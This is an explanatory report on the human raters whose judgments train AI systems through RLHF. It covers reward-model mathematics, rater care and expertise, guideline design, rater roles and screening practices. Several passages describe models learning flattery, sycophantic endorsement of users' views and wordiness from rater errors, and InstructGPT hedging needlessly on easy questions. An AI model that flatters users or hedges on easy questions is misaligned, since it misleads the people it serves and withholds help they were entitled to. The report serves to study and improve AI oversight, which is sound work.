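# Human raters as a limit on AI oversight: how to choose, train, pay and check the people whose judgments train AI systems

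## What human raters do and how their judgments shape a model

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. That training alone does not produce an assistant that answers usefully or refuses sensibly, and nobody has found a formula that a computer could use to identify a good answer. Developers therefore pay human raters to judge what the model writes, then use those judgments to train and test it. Companies also call raters annotators, labelers or AI trainers. According to an internal document cited in Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, some of OpenAI's projects include more than ten thousand contractors. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

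Raters also do much of the oversight of AI. Developers depend at many points on someone reading a model's output and judging it correctly, both to find out whether the model behaves well and to change it if it doesn't.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who has kept the deposit. The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A is short and gives the right deadline for a claim. Answer B is longer and warmer but gives the wrong deadline. A rater sees both and picks one.

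Rating interfaces vary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early one from the AI company Anthropic, in which the rater talked with the model and then marked a preference on an eight-point scale, where the even number of points ruled out ties. The developers still reduced each mark to a record of which answer won. Developers prefer asking raters to compare answers over asking them to write examples, partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a comparison is only relative, and the rater has to choose even when both answers are wrong.

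Each record of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one is an item of preference data. Thousands of these go into a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of the two answers to it, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point for A gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

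Lambert explains that the developer fits the reward model by adjusting its weights to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. If the model already scored response A two points above response B and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.13 and little changes. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 2.13, and the correction to the gap between the scores is about seven times as strong. A mistaken click on an easy pair therefore changes the reward model more than a correct click does.

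The last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the reinforcement learning itself. The language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the goal as the average reward minus β × KL. KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of its starting version, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

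No rater reads the answers in that last step. If enough raters preferred answers like B for their length and warmth, the reward model will score those qualities highly, and training will produce long, warm answers even on subjects no rater saw. Lambert lists several habits that pass from preference data into models in this way: wordiness, heavy formatting, flattery of the user's stated beliefs, and undue weight on how an answer begins.

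Developers repeat this loop because comparisons work best when the answers come from the current family of models. Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. In Lambert's example, a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer can expect to discard more data from the early batches than from the late ones.

### The care level

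The Bradley-Terry model treats a rater's choice as a slightly noisy reading of the answers' quality. It has no place for a rater who did not read them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add one. In their model a rater attends to a share θ of the items, the care level, and on the rest chooses at random. The chance that the rater records a preference for the first answer is then

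θp + (1 − θ)/2

where p is the chance that a fully attentive rater would prefer it, and θ runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers the items the rater judged, the second the coin flips, half of which land on the first answer anyway. Take a pair for which p is 0.9. At θ = 1 the observed chance is 0.9, at θ = 0.6 it is 0.74, and at θ = 0 it is 0.5.

The formula for the observed chance can be rearranged as ½ + θ(p − ½). Carelessness therefore moves the observed preference toward a coin flip but never reverses it, so a developer can recover the lost signal by collecting more ratings. For closely matched answers, the number needed grows roughly as 1/θ². If carelessness lowers θ from 1 to ½, the developer needs about four times as many ratings.

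Liu and colleagues also give a second version, in which θ multiplies the score gap inside the Bradley-Terry formula. This version describes a different kind of rater. In the coin-flip version, a rater with θ = 0.6 favors the better answer at most 80% of the time, however obvious the pair, because the rater guesses on four items in ten without looking. In the second version, a rater with the same θ is less reliable on close pairs but nearly certain to favor the better answer on obvious ones. The term "care level" refers to θ only in the coin-flip version.

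Both versions assume that a rater's lapses are honest. One contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, described to Cox the habits of choosing at random without attention to the results and choosing the worst answer on purpose. Random choices correspond to θ = 0. Deliberately bad ones amount to θ = −1, which is outside the model's range, and they cancel good ratings rather than just diluting them. This is one anonymous account, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

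### Where else judgment enters in 2026

Comparisons are no longer the only form of rating, and perhaps not the main one. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces a move from single overall verdicts toward rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria to check one at a time. For the tenant's question, a rubric might give five points for the right deadline, two for advising a written demand first, and minus four for advising a threat. An AI grader usually scores the criteria, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores.

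Professionals write many of these lists. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the work to designing the bar exam. A bad criterion distorts the score of every answer that the grader checks against it, whereas a misjudged comparison affects only one record. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system that generates rubrics automatically, dropped the chemistry part of one professional benchmark because its expert-written criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

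Human judgment also enters in these places:

- **Safety labels.** Raters mark whether a request or an answer breaks the developer's rules, or shows some milder fault. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations; part of their job is to check that the answers do not flatter the user too much or present the chatbot as a person.
- **Red-team harm ratings.** People try to provoke a model into harmful output and then rate how harmful the result is. Kim, in *Mercor*, a company profile for investors, counts red-teaming among the jobs for which AI labs need domain experts.
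- **Benchmark answers.** Somebody has to supply the answers against which a test marks a model. These are less solid than they look: the *Rubricon* team found that the human-written responses in HealthBench do not score highly under HealthBench's own expert rubrics, and stopped treating them as model answers.
- **Public voting.** On Arena, a public website, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie. Chatbot companies sometimes show their own users two answers in the same way. These voters are unpaid, and nobody has trained them.
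- **Spot checks of AI graders.** In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, the researchers had 41,180 criteria to check, far too many to grade by hand. They used an AI grader and tested it on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the grader matched the physicians at 0.707, and the physicians matched one another at 0.681.

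Some projects combine several of these. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models in law, legal annotators wrote the rubrics, and fixed rules or an AI model scored the answers. A person then checked each resulting pair, and the developers kept only the pairs where that person agreed with the automatic preference.

Developers have largely stopped asking raters whether an answer is correct when a computer can check it. Computers can run a program's tests, compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, and verify a formal proof with proof-checking software. They can also check some matters of form, such as whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. People still decide what to check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that verifying the outcome does not determine what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also care about style, consistency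 or length. People must also write the problems, and Lambert names prompts and very hard tasks as the other main use of human data today. Raters' direct verdicts now matter most for questions like the tenant's, where no program can check the answer.

### When raters are the bottleneck

The claim that human raters limit AI oversight can be tested if it means that, on a given task, better judging would improve the model more than more data or a better algorithm would. A developer could train the same starting model three times at similar cost: once on the same items with better judgments, once on more items with judgments of the original quality, and once with an improved training method. The developer would need to compare the results using a measure independent of the original raters, such as questions with known answers, because a model trained to please a group of raters will look good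 to that group whether or not they judged well.

The answer may differ from task to task, and it should also depend on the kind of error. More data can correct the random errors that come from carelessness, so careless raters increase the number of ratings needed, but better judging is not the only remedy. No amount of data corrects systematic error, which leans the same way across raters. There is also a serious case against the bottleneck claim. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that this kind of training withstands erroneous rewards, and the bottleneck claim fails wherever that holds for raters' errors.

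*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the best-known reason to expect that the judge's quality matters a great deal. It discusses debate, a proposed training method in which two AI agents argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The agents are trained only to win. With a strong judge, this can produce better answers than the judge could have reached alone, because people can often follow an argument they couldn't have invented and check a fact once someone has pointed to it. With a weak judge, debate amplifies bad judgment instead. If the judge readily accepts claims that confirm a prejudice, the agent that supplies them will win.

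From this they suggested that there may be a threshold of ability in the judge, above which the method works and below which it fails. They wrote that this was only an intuition, and that the region between success and failure might be very wide. It might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. They also did not know whether people are above or below the threshold. This matters in practice because any improvement in raters would help somewhat if success rises gradually with ability, but if the threshold is sharp, a modest improvement could either make the method work or have no effect, depending on how able the raters were to begin with.

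Their own trials were informal and settled little. In one, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who believed the dishonest one. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't notice and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, on a different question, the judges could interrupt, and all of them picked the honest side.

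Only part of the argument applies to ordinary rating. The help that lets a judge see more is mostly missing, because nobody points out to the rater that answer B has the wrong deadline. The rater's errors still matter, because RLHF trains the model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including whatever raters were wrong to like.

### Three things a rater can lack

A rater may choose answer B because they lack care, knowledge or moral judgment. A careless rater may click without reading the answers. Another may read both carefully but not know the deadline. If B also advises the tenant to threaten the landlord with a false report to the tax office, a third may know the law, read every word, and see nothing wrong with that advice.

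Irving and Askell's list of human limits includes cognitive and ethical biases, missing domain knowledge, and questions too large for a person to think through in the time available. It doesn't include carelessness, because they were picturing a judge who tries. That is reasonable in a thought experiment, but it's a poor assumption about raters who are paid per task.

These three problems show up differently in raters' choices. A careless rater who sees the same pair again next week may well choose differently. The rater who does not know the deadline will choose B again, and so will colleagues with the same gap in knowledge, so close agreement among them does not show that they are right. Only someone who knows the subject can expose the error. *Rubricon* had non-experts redo 367 expert judgments from a benchmark in finance, consulting and physics. The two groups agreed on 64% of the judgments,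 while chance alone would have produced about 50%. Corrected for chance, their agreement gives a kappa of 0.281, where 1 is perfect agreement. Missing knowledge is the most likely explanation, though unclear criteria could account for some of the disagreement.

Moral judgment is the hardest of the three to test, because there is often no answer that all sides accept. When two attentive and well-informed raters disagree about the threat to the landlord, one of them may have poor judgment, or they may hold different values that a developer should not try to correct.

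## Deciding what the ratings stand for and writing the guidelines

When two raters disagree about the threat to the landlord, whether one of them has made a mistake depends on what the developer wants the ratings to stand for. The raters might stand in for the company's own staff, tell the staff something they don't know, or decide on behalf of the public. A developer has to settle this before hiring raters, because who makes a good rater depends on the purpose.

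Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these roles extension, evidence and authority.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to look at. A good rater answers as the designers would have. The designers can overrule any verdict they dislike, since their view is the only standard.

When ratings serve as evidence, a rater's verdict gives the designers a reason to change their minds. If the verdict is evidence about a fact, the rater needs relevant knowledge. One lawyer's view that the threat is a crime, for example, should outweigh the guesses of ten laypeople. If it is evidence about what a community believes, the developer needs either people who are good at sensing others' views or a representative sample, as in a poll.

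When raters act as an authority, their verdict binds the developer because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature. He doesn't think a lone rater has this authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to follow the result. The second condition is hard to meet because the developer also writes the questions and pays the raters. Coyne replies that organizations do give power to bodies they have created, as governments do with independent agencies. But a company that keeps the right to discard inconvenient votes hasn't given its raters this authority.

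The roles lead to different choices at every later step:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgments | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold questions answered by the designers; agreement among raters | Usually one verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
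| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither the designers' gold questions nor agreement | Keep the share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither the designers' gold questions nor agreement | A question of fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

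The advice on checking is the easiest to get wrong. Close agreement among raters is a good sign when they are judging a drug dose. But when they are judging offensiveness, the developer needs to measure the spread of opinion, so agreement produced by removing everyone who disagreed with the majority is worthless.

Coyne recommends choosing a role for each kind of judgment instead of one for the whole project. Ratings of tone can serve as extension, since the developer owns the product and no outsider has a claim to decide how chatty it is. Ratings on medication doses should serve as evidence about facts, and ratings on repeating offensive words from popular songs should serve as evidence about community views. He assigns the 2020 US election to authority because, although the winner is a matter of fact, he thinks the public should have a say in whether a chatbot names the winner or declines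 to answer. Separate streams of ratings cost more, and somebody must still decide how much each one counts when they conflict. Coyne leaves that open, though he points out that with a single stream, each rater does the same weighting without anyone else seeing it.

Ratings can serve as both evidence and authority in the same project, just as a jury's verdict carries weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how courts select them. Extension is incompatible with authority, because choosing raters for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that gave them authority. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, unless the designers only want to follow the facts or the community.

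### One health question, asked three ways

A user tells a chatbot that they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use this case to show that accuracy, referral to experts and calming the patient can each favor a different reply. Suppose that answer A names depression, diabetes and a brain tumor as possible causes and urges the user to see a doctor now. Answer B calls poor sleep the likeliest cause and suggests seeing a doctor if two weeks of better sleep don't help. A developer could ask raters about this pair in three ways:

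- **Extension:** "Our policy is to refer users with unexplained symptoms to a doctor and to avoid alarming them. Which answer fits the policy better?" This measures how the raters read the policy. If they split, the policy probably needs a sentence on which of its two aims comes first.
- **Evidence:** "Given what you know of medicine, which answer gives the more accurate account of the likely causes and of when to see a doctor?" This measures medical belief, and is worth asking only of people who have some medical knowledge.
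- **Authority:** "As a representative of the public, do you think a chatbot should be free to suggest waiting two weeks when someone describes these symptoms?" This measures how much risk a representative group would accept. It has no answer key.

A physician could, without contradiction, judge B more accurate, judge A a better fit with the policy, and vote against letting chatbots suggest waiting. If the developer asks only which answer is better, each rater decides which of these questions to answer, and the reward model learns from an unknown mix of answers to different questions.

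### Two projects from 2022

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, is Coyne's main example of extension. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their agreement with the researchers. They also wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They named other influences on the model, including the contractors' own preferences and those of the customers who supplied the prompts, and did not claim that any of these groups was the right one to follow.

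Even so, the ratings did not fully match what the researchers wanted. While collecting training data, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they said was what they really cared about. They had postponed the harder problem of teaching the model when to refuse. Better raters could not have fixed the mismatch, because even a rater who followed the training instructions perfectly would have taught the model different priorities from the researchers' own.

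Anthropic's researchers took the opposite approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. They chose raters by reading samples of their conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. Coyne classes this as evidence, since the researchers valued the raters' judgment for its quality and not for its likeness to their own. But the crowd was small. When the team reviewed its workers, about twenty had produced some 80% of the data.

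The researchers later found that they agreed with their raters on only about 63% of comparisons, where coin flips would give 50%. If the raters' role had been extension, this would have been a plain failure. Because their role was evidence, the figure is harder to interpret, since either side could be wrong. But the raters also often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, which was a mistake under any role. The researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful, but this general appeal to honesty didn't prevent the mistake. Opening a link takes seconds, so the problem was more a lack of care than a lack of knowledge.

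### How a project can contradict itself

Coyne describes three failures that follow from mixing the roles or leaving them unstated.

Self-defeat occurs when one part of a project undermines another, as when a developer wants to learn a community's standards but drops raters who disagree with the developer's staff. Coyne also cites Anthropic's 2022 project, arguing that the researchers diluted their raters' independent judgment by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. This example is weaker than it sounds, because Bai and colleagues describe the Slack channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

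Fragmentation occurs when unclear instructions leave raters doing different jobs. Coyne's example is InstructGPT's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't tell raters whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of these words. The full guidelines define all three words at length, but for borderline cases they ask raters which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which brings in personal taste.

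Raters can disagree because they interpret a single word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater could give the same answers again a month later, so a consistency test would not expose the difference. The developer might mistake the resulting disagreement for a clash of values, when the remedy is to rewrite the question.

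Misattribution occurs when the public description of a project doesn't match how it works. For example, a company might remove panelists who gave answers its staff disliked, then announce that a representative panel decided how its chatbot discusses abortion. If the chatbot then did harm, the company could blame the panel, even though its own staff had kept control of the outcome. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering" and considers misattribution particularly serious.

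All of these roles assume that the rater has a view to report, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always so. Sixty years of survey research show that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. When the team removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many comparisons rest on stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. They expect the problem to arise on unfamiliar questions about values, where developers may most want guidance.

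### What the guidelines leave to the rater

However carefully a developer writes its principles, some cases remain for the rater to settle. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude discretion, by analogy with the discretion of judges, and propose a way to measure it. They take a list of principles and ask, for each pair of answers, which answer each principle favors. There are three possible results:

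- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other. The rater has nothing to decide.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each answer. The rater has to choose which principle wins.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer. The rater can choose freely, and the principles can't explain the choice.

The team then computes two quantities from the raters' recorded choices. Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs on which the rater chose against the principles. Supremacy is the share of conflicts between two given principles in which the rater sided with the first. The team estimates a weight for each principle from the supremacy figures, using the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of answers.

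They applied this to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and to a safety dataset from Peking University, using 21 principles from an earlier public consultation. The principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs, but raters went against a consensus among the principles 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and between 14% and 20% of the time in the Peking data. No principle took priority in every conflict, but Anthropic's raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech.

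If random clicking were the only cause of the 28.9%, the raters' care level would have to be about 0.42, since a rater who guesses goes against the consensus half the time. Other causes are likely. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which answer fit each principle better, so some of the disagreement may come from that model's misreadings. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other twenty don't distinguish between the answers. And the raters had never been shown these principles. Anthropic had asked them only which of two answers was more harmful, so a rater could answer that correctly and still go against a "consensus" about helpfulness. The 28.9% is therefore weak evidence that the raters were arbitrary. A developer would learn more from this method if it used the project's own guidelines and people checked the model's reading of them.

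The analysis also suggests a limit to what better rules can do. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs where no principle favors either option, but it probably creates more conflicts. Making principles narrower reduces conflict, but more pairs may then fall outside all of them.

### Vague and detailed guidelines

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how the amount of detail in guidelines affects labeling. They randomly assigned 60 people to three equal groups, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

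| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters were assigned to groups at random, so most of the gap comes from the instructions rather than the quality of the raters. A developer who sees a kappa of 0.2 should check the guidelines before replacing the raters. The short definition did not help, and the raters who read it seem to have relied on their own opinions. The high kappa does not show that the labels were right, since raters can agree just as closely when they apply a bad definition.

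*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) collects examples of published guidelines, which range from vague to very detailed. One research team asked raters how much an edited response improved "alignment with human values" without defining the phrase. For LaMDA, an early chatbot, Google defined safety in detail, based on its own AI principles, but still asked raters to use their common sense. OpenAI's guidelines for judging book summaries even included a preference for the present tense.

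Detailed guidelines are most useful when they settle trade-offs. InstructGPT's raters could rank a more helpful answer above a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. The tenant's question is a legal one, so raters should rank the short answer with the right deadline higher. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, avoids the trade-off by having raters score helpfulness and safety separately. Raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and must ignore safety. A bare refusal gets 0 even if refusing was right, and a refusal that suggests a useful next step can get 1.

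Vague instructions are better when the developer wants to know what people like. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how much a chatbot should use what it remembers about a person. The researchers asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive and avoided presenting more personalization as better, since that would have revealed the answer they were looking for. The drawback was that the ratings were inconsistent. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favored the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

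Developers also tend to give expert raters open-ended instructions, out of respect for their judgment. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that even experts can judge citations lazily or by rules of thumb, and suggests giving them clear criteria for citations or tools that make the cited material easier to read.

### When raters follow the letter

The argument against detailed guidelines is that raters may apply a rule where it defeats its purpose. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this had happened with InstructGPT, which hedged on easy questions after they had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers did not test their explanation by changing the instruction, so it remains a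 plausible guess.

Stronger evidence comes from *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), which tested splitting a judgment into a checklist. The researchers invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school-meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Some participants read the rule and judged whether an item broke it. Others never saw the rule and only marked whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers counted an item as a violation if any feature was marked. They used 2,000 items for each rule and collected 20 judgments per item from each group.

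The checklist led to more recorded violations under all four rules. For a typical item, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by about 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the rule. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The gap between the groups persisted when the researchers told the checklist group what the features were for. People apparently need stronger grounds to declare that someone broke a rule than to tick a box on a checklist.

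Rubrics split judgments in much the same way, so a rubric can be easy to apply and still measure something other than the overall judgment it replaces. Sometimes the rubric is still the better choice. For example, a nutritionist who wants to know how much sugar is in the meals should prefer the checklist. But a developer who wants to know whether a school broke its policy should ask raters about the policy, or at least compare the rubric's results with direct verdicts on a sample of items.

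Detailed guidelines are also expensive to write and slow to learn, and they never cover everything. Facebook's content moderators had 300 pages of them, according to a 2021 leak that Röttger and colleagues cite. A developer can reduce the risk that raters apply rules too literally by stating the purpose of each rule beside it, adding examples of cases where raters shouldn't follow it, and letting raters flag items for which it works badly. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds a simple step, in which raters record the guideline they applied to each item. Most projects don't keep this information. If raters start choosing answers full of needless hedging, the developer can then look up which rule they were applying.

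## Choosing raters for knowledge and skill

A developer can instruct raters to value a correct deadline over a friendly tone, but a rater who doesn't know the deadline can't follow that instruction. The developer has to find people who know the subject or can look it up reliably, and choose them before seeing much of their work.

Developers have four main ways to screen applicants. They can ask for credentials, such as a degree or years in a job. They can give applicants a work sample, which is a short batch of the items they would later judge. They can label some items themselves and measure how often the applicant agrees. Or they can interview applicants, which at least one large data firm now uses an AI system to do.

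### InstructGPT's four tests

The best-documented early screening is the one for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues drew candidates from the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI, and compared them on four points:

- Candidates flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were sexual, violent or political. The researchers had labeled the same items and measured agreement.
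- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed tact, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that covered many groups, but the law did not allow them to hire by demographic traits.

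The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for writing. Because the last criterion was subjective, they used their own judgment to make the final choice from anonymized results.

A soft cutoff makes sense because a short test measures agreement only roughly. On 50 comparisons, a candidate whose true agreement rate is 75% could easily score from 63% to 87%. It takes about 400 comparisons to narrow that range to 71–79%. A much higher cutoff would also have been unrealistic, since the researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

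Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening, to check whether people who had produced none of the training data would like the model too, and they did. The unscreened raters agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened ones, at 77.3% against 72.6%, so screening didn't produce a more unanimous team. It may still have produced a team that was better with sensitive material, which was the aim of three of the four tests. Only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained such material, so a difference there would hardly show in the overall agreement rate. The researchers didn't train a second model on the unscreened group's judgments, so the effect of screening on the model is unknown.

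These tests suit raters who extend the designers' judgment. None of them checked whether a candidate knew any law or medicine. Raters would need such knowledge if their verdicts were to serve as evidence about facts.

### What data firms and laboratories ask for now

Data firms now advertise their raters' expertise. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the brokers that supply AI developers with programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge advertises lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records.

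The same article describes how Mercor hired a former freelance journalist, who is given the pseudonym Katya. An AI system called Melvin interviewed her, asking specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work, subject to a background check. Her first project, writing model answers and criteria for judging them, was close to her trade. On her next one she judged a chatbot's conversations with people who seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. This is one person's experience, but it points to a weakness in screening people only once, because a firm can choose someone for one skill and then give them work that needs another. An interview about past jobs also can't establish whether the applicant would notice a bad answer.

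To write tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work from 44 occupations, applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a résumé with signs of recognition, promotion and management (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% were accepted, and those who were had 14 years of experience on average. The researchers read all the early tasks, promoted people who consistently wrote good ones to reviewer, and made the best reviewers responsible for finding and mentoring others.

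Work samples can mislead too, especially short ones. For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), researchers admitted workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, after marking their answers to three real tasks by hand. These workers agreed moderately on whether a summary contained any factual error, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement) of 0.53. Alpha was only 0.19 for errors that distort something in the original article. Three tasks are too few to separate good raters from lucky ones. If passing means getting all three right, a rater who is right 70% of the time will pass about one time in three, and one who is right 90% of the time will fail about one time in four.

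### What non-experts miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what ordinary raters overlook. Crowdworkers marked specific errors in chatbot answers, while a separate group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or with authority, and compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors, and they missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' checks found fewer.

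Inattention doesn't explain this well. To test for it, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt, and in a related part of the study raters marked these down more than 97% of the time. But the "experts" in the comparison were the three researchers, who had no special knowledge of most of the subjects and knew what they were looking for. Their main advantage was probably that they took the trouble to check. Giving raters more time and requiring them to look up each claim might have closed much of the gap.

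On harder questions, raters without the right expertise can fail even with time and a search engine. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the scores from GPQA's release. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the right field got 65% right, or 74% after an adjustment for problems they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, where guessing gives 25%, though they spent an average of more than half an hour per question with full web access. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so non-experts might do better as raters than these scores suggest. But the experts were wrong on at least a quarter of the questions, so a developer shouldn't assume that one expert's verdict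 on a question this hard is correct.

The GPQA Diamond subset overstates the gap between experts and non-experts because it contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

Newer studies compare raters on subtler skills. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that GPT-5.6 gave to people who were upset or wanted advice. The study looked at whether the answers soothed the person, reframed the situation, or endorsed the person's account of what happened and who was to blame. Two raters from a university counseling program each judged 60 answers using a rubric, and about three laypeople judged each answer using a simplified version of it.

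| Behavior | Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | Agreement between the lay average and the expert average (kappa) | Cases both experts marked present that the lay majority caught | Cases both experts marked absent that the lay majority also marked absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.53 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.51 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.41 | 60% | 86% |

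The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had marked. This matters for training because endorsement can feel like support. When Chi and colleagues told the model to act as a close friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than when they told it to act as a therapist, but the lay raters found the two versions about equally helpful. A reward model trained on their overall preferences would learn to penalize the close-friend version little more than the therapist version.

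The evidence that experts are better at spotting endorsement is weaker than the 60% suggests. With only 30 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts also agreed on all of those cases, so the sample leaves out the ones they found hard. Across all the answers, the lay average matched the expert average about as closely as the two experts matched each other.

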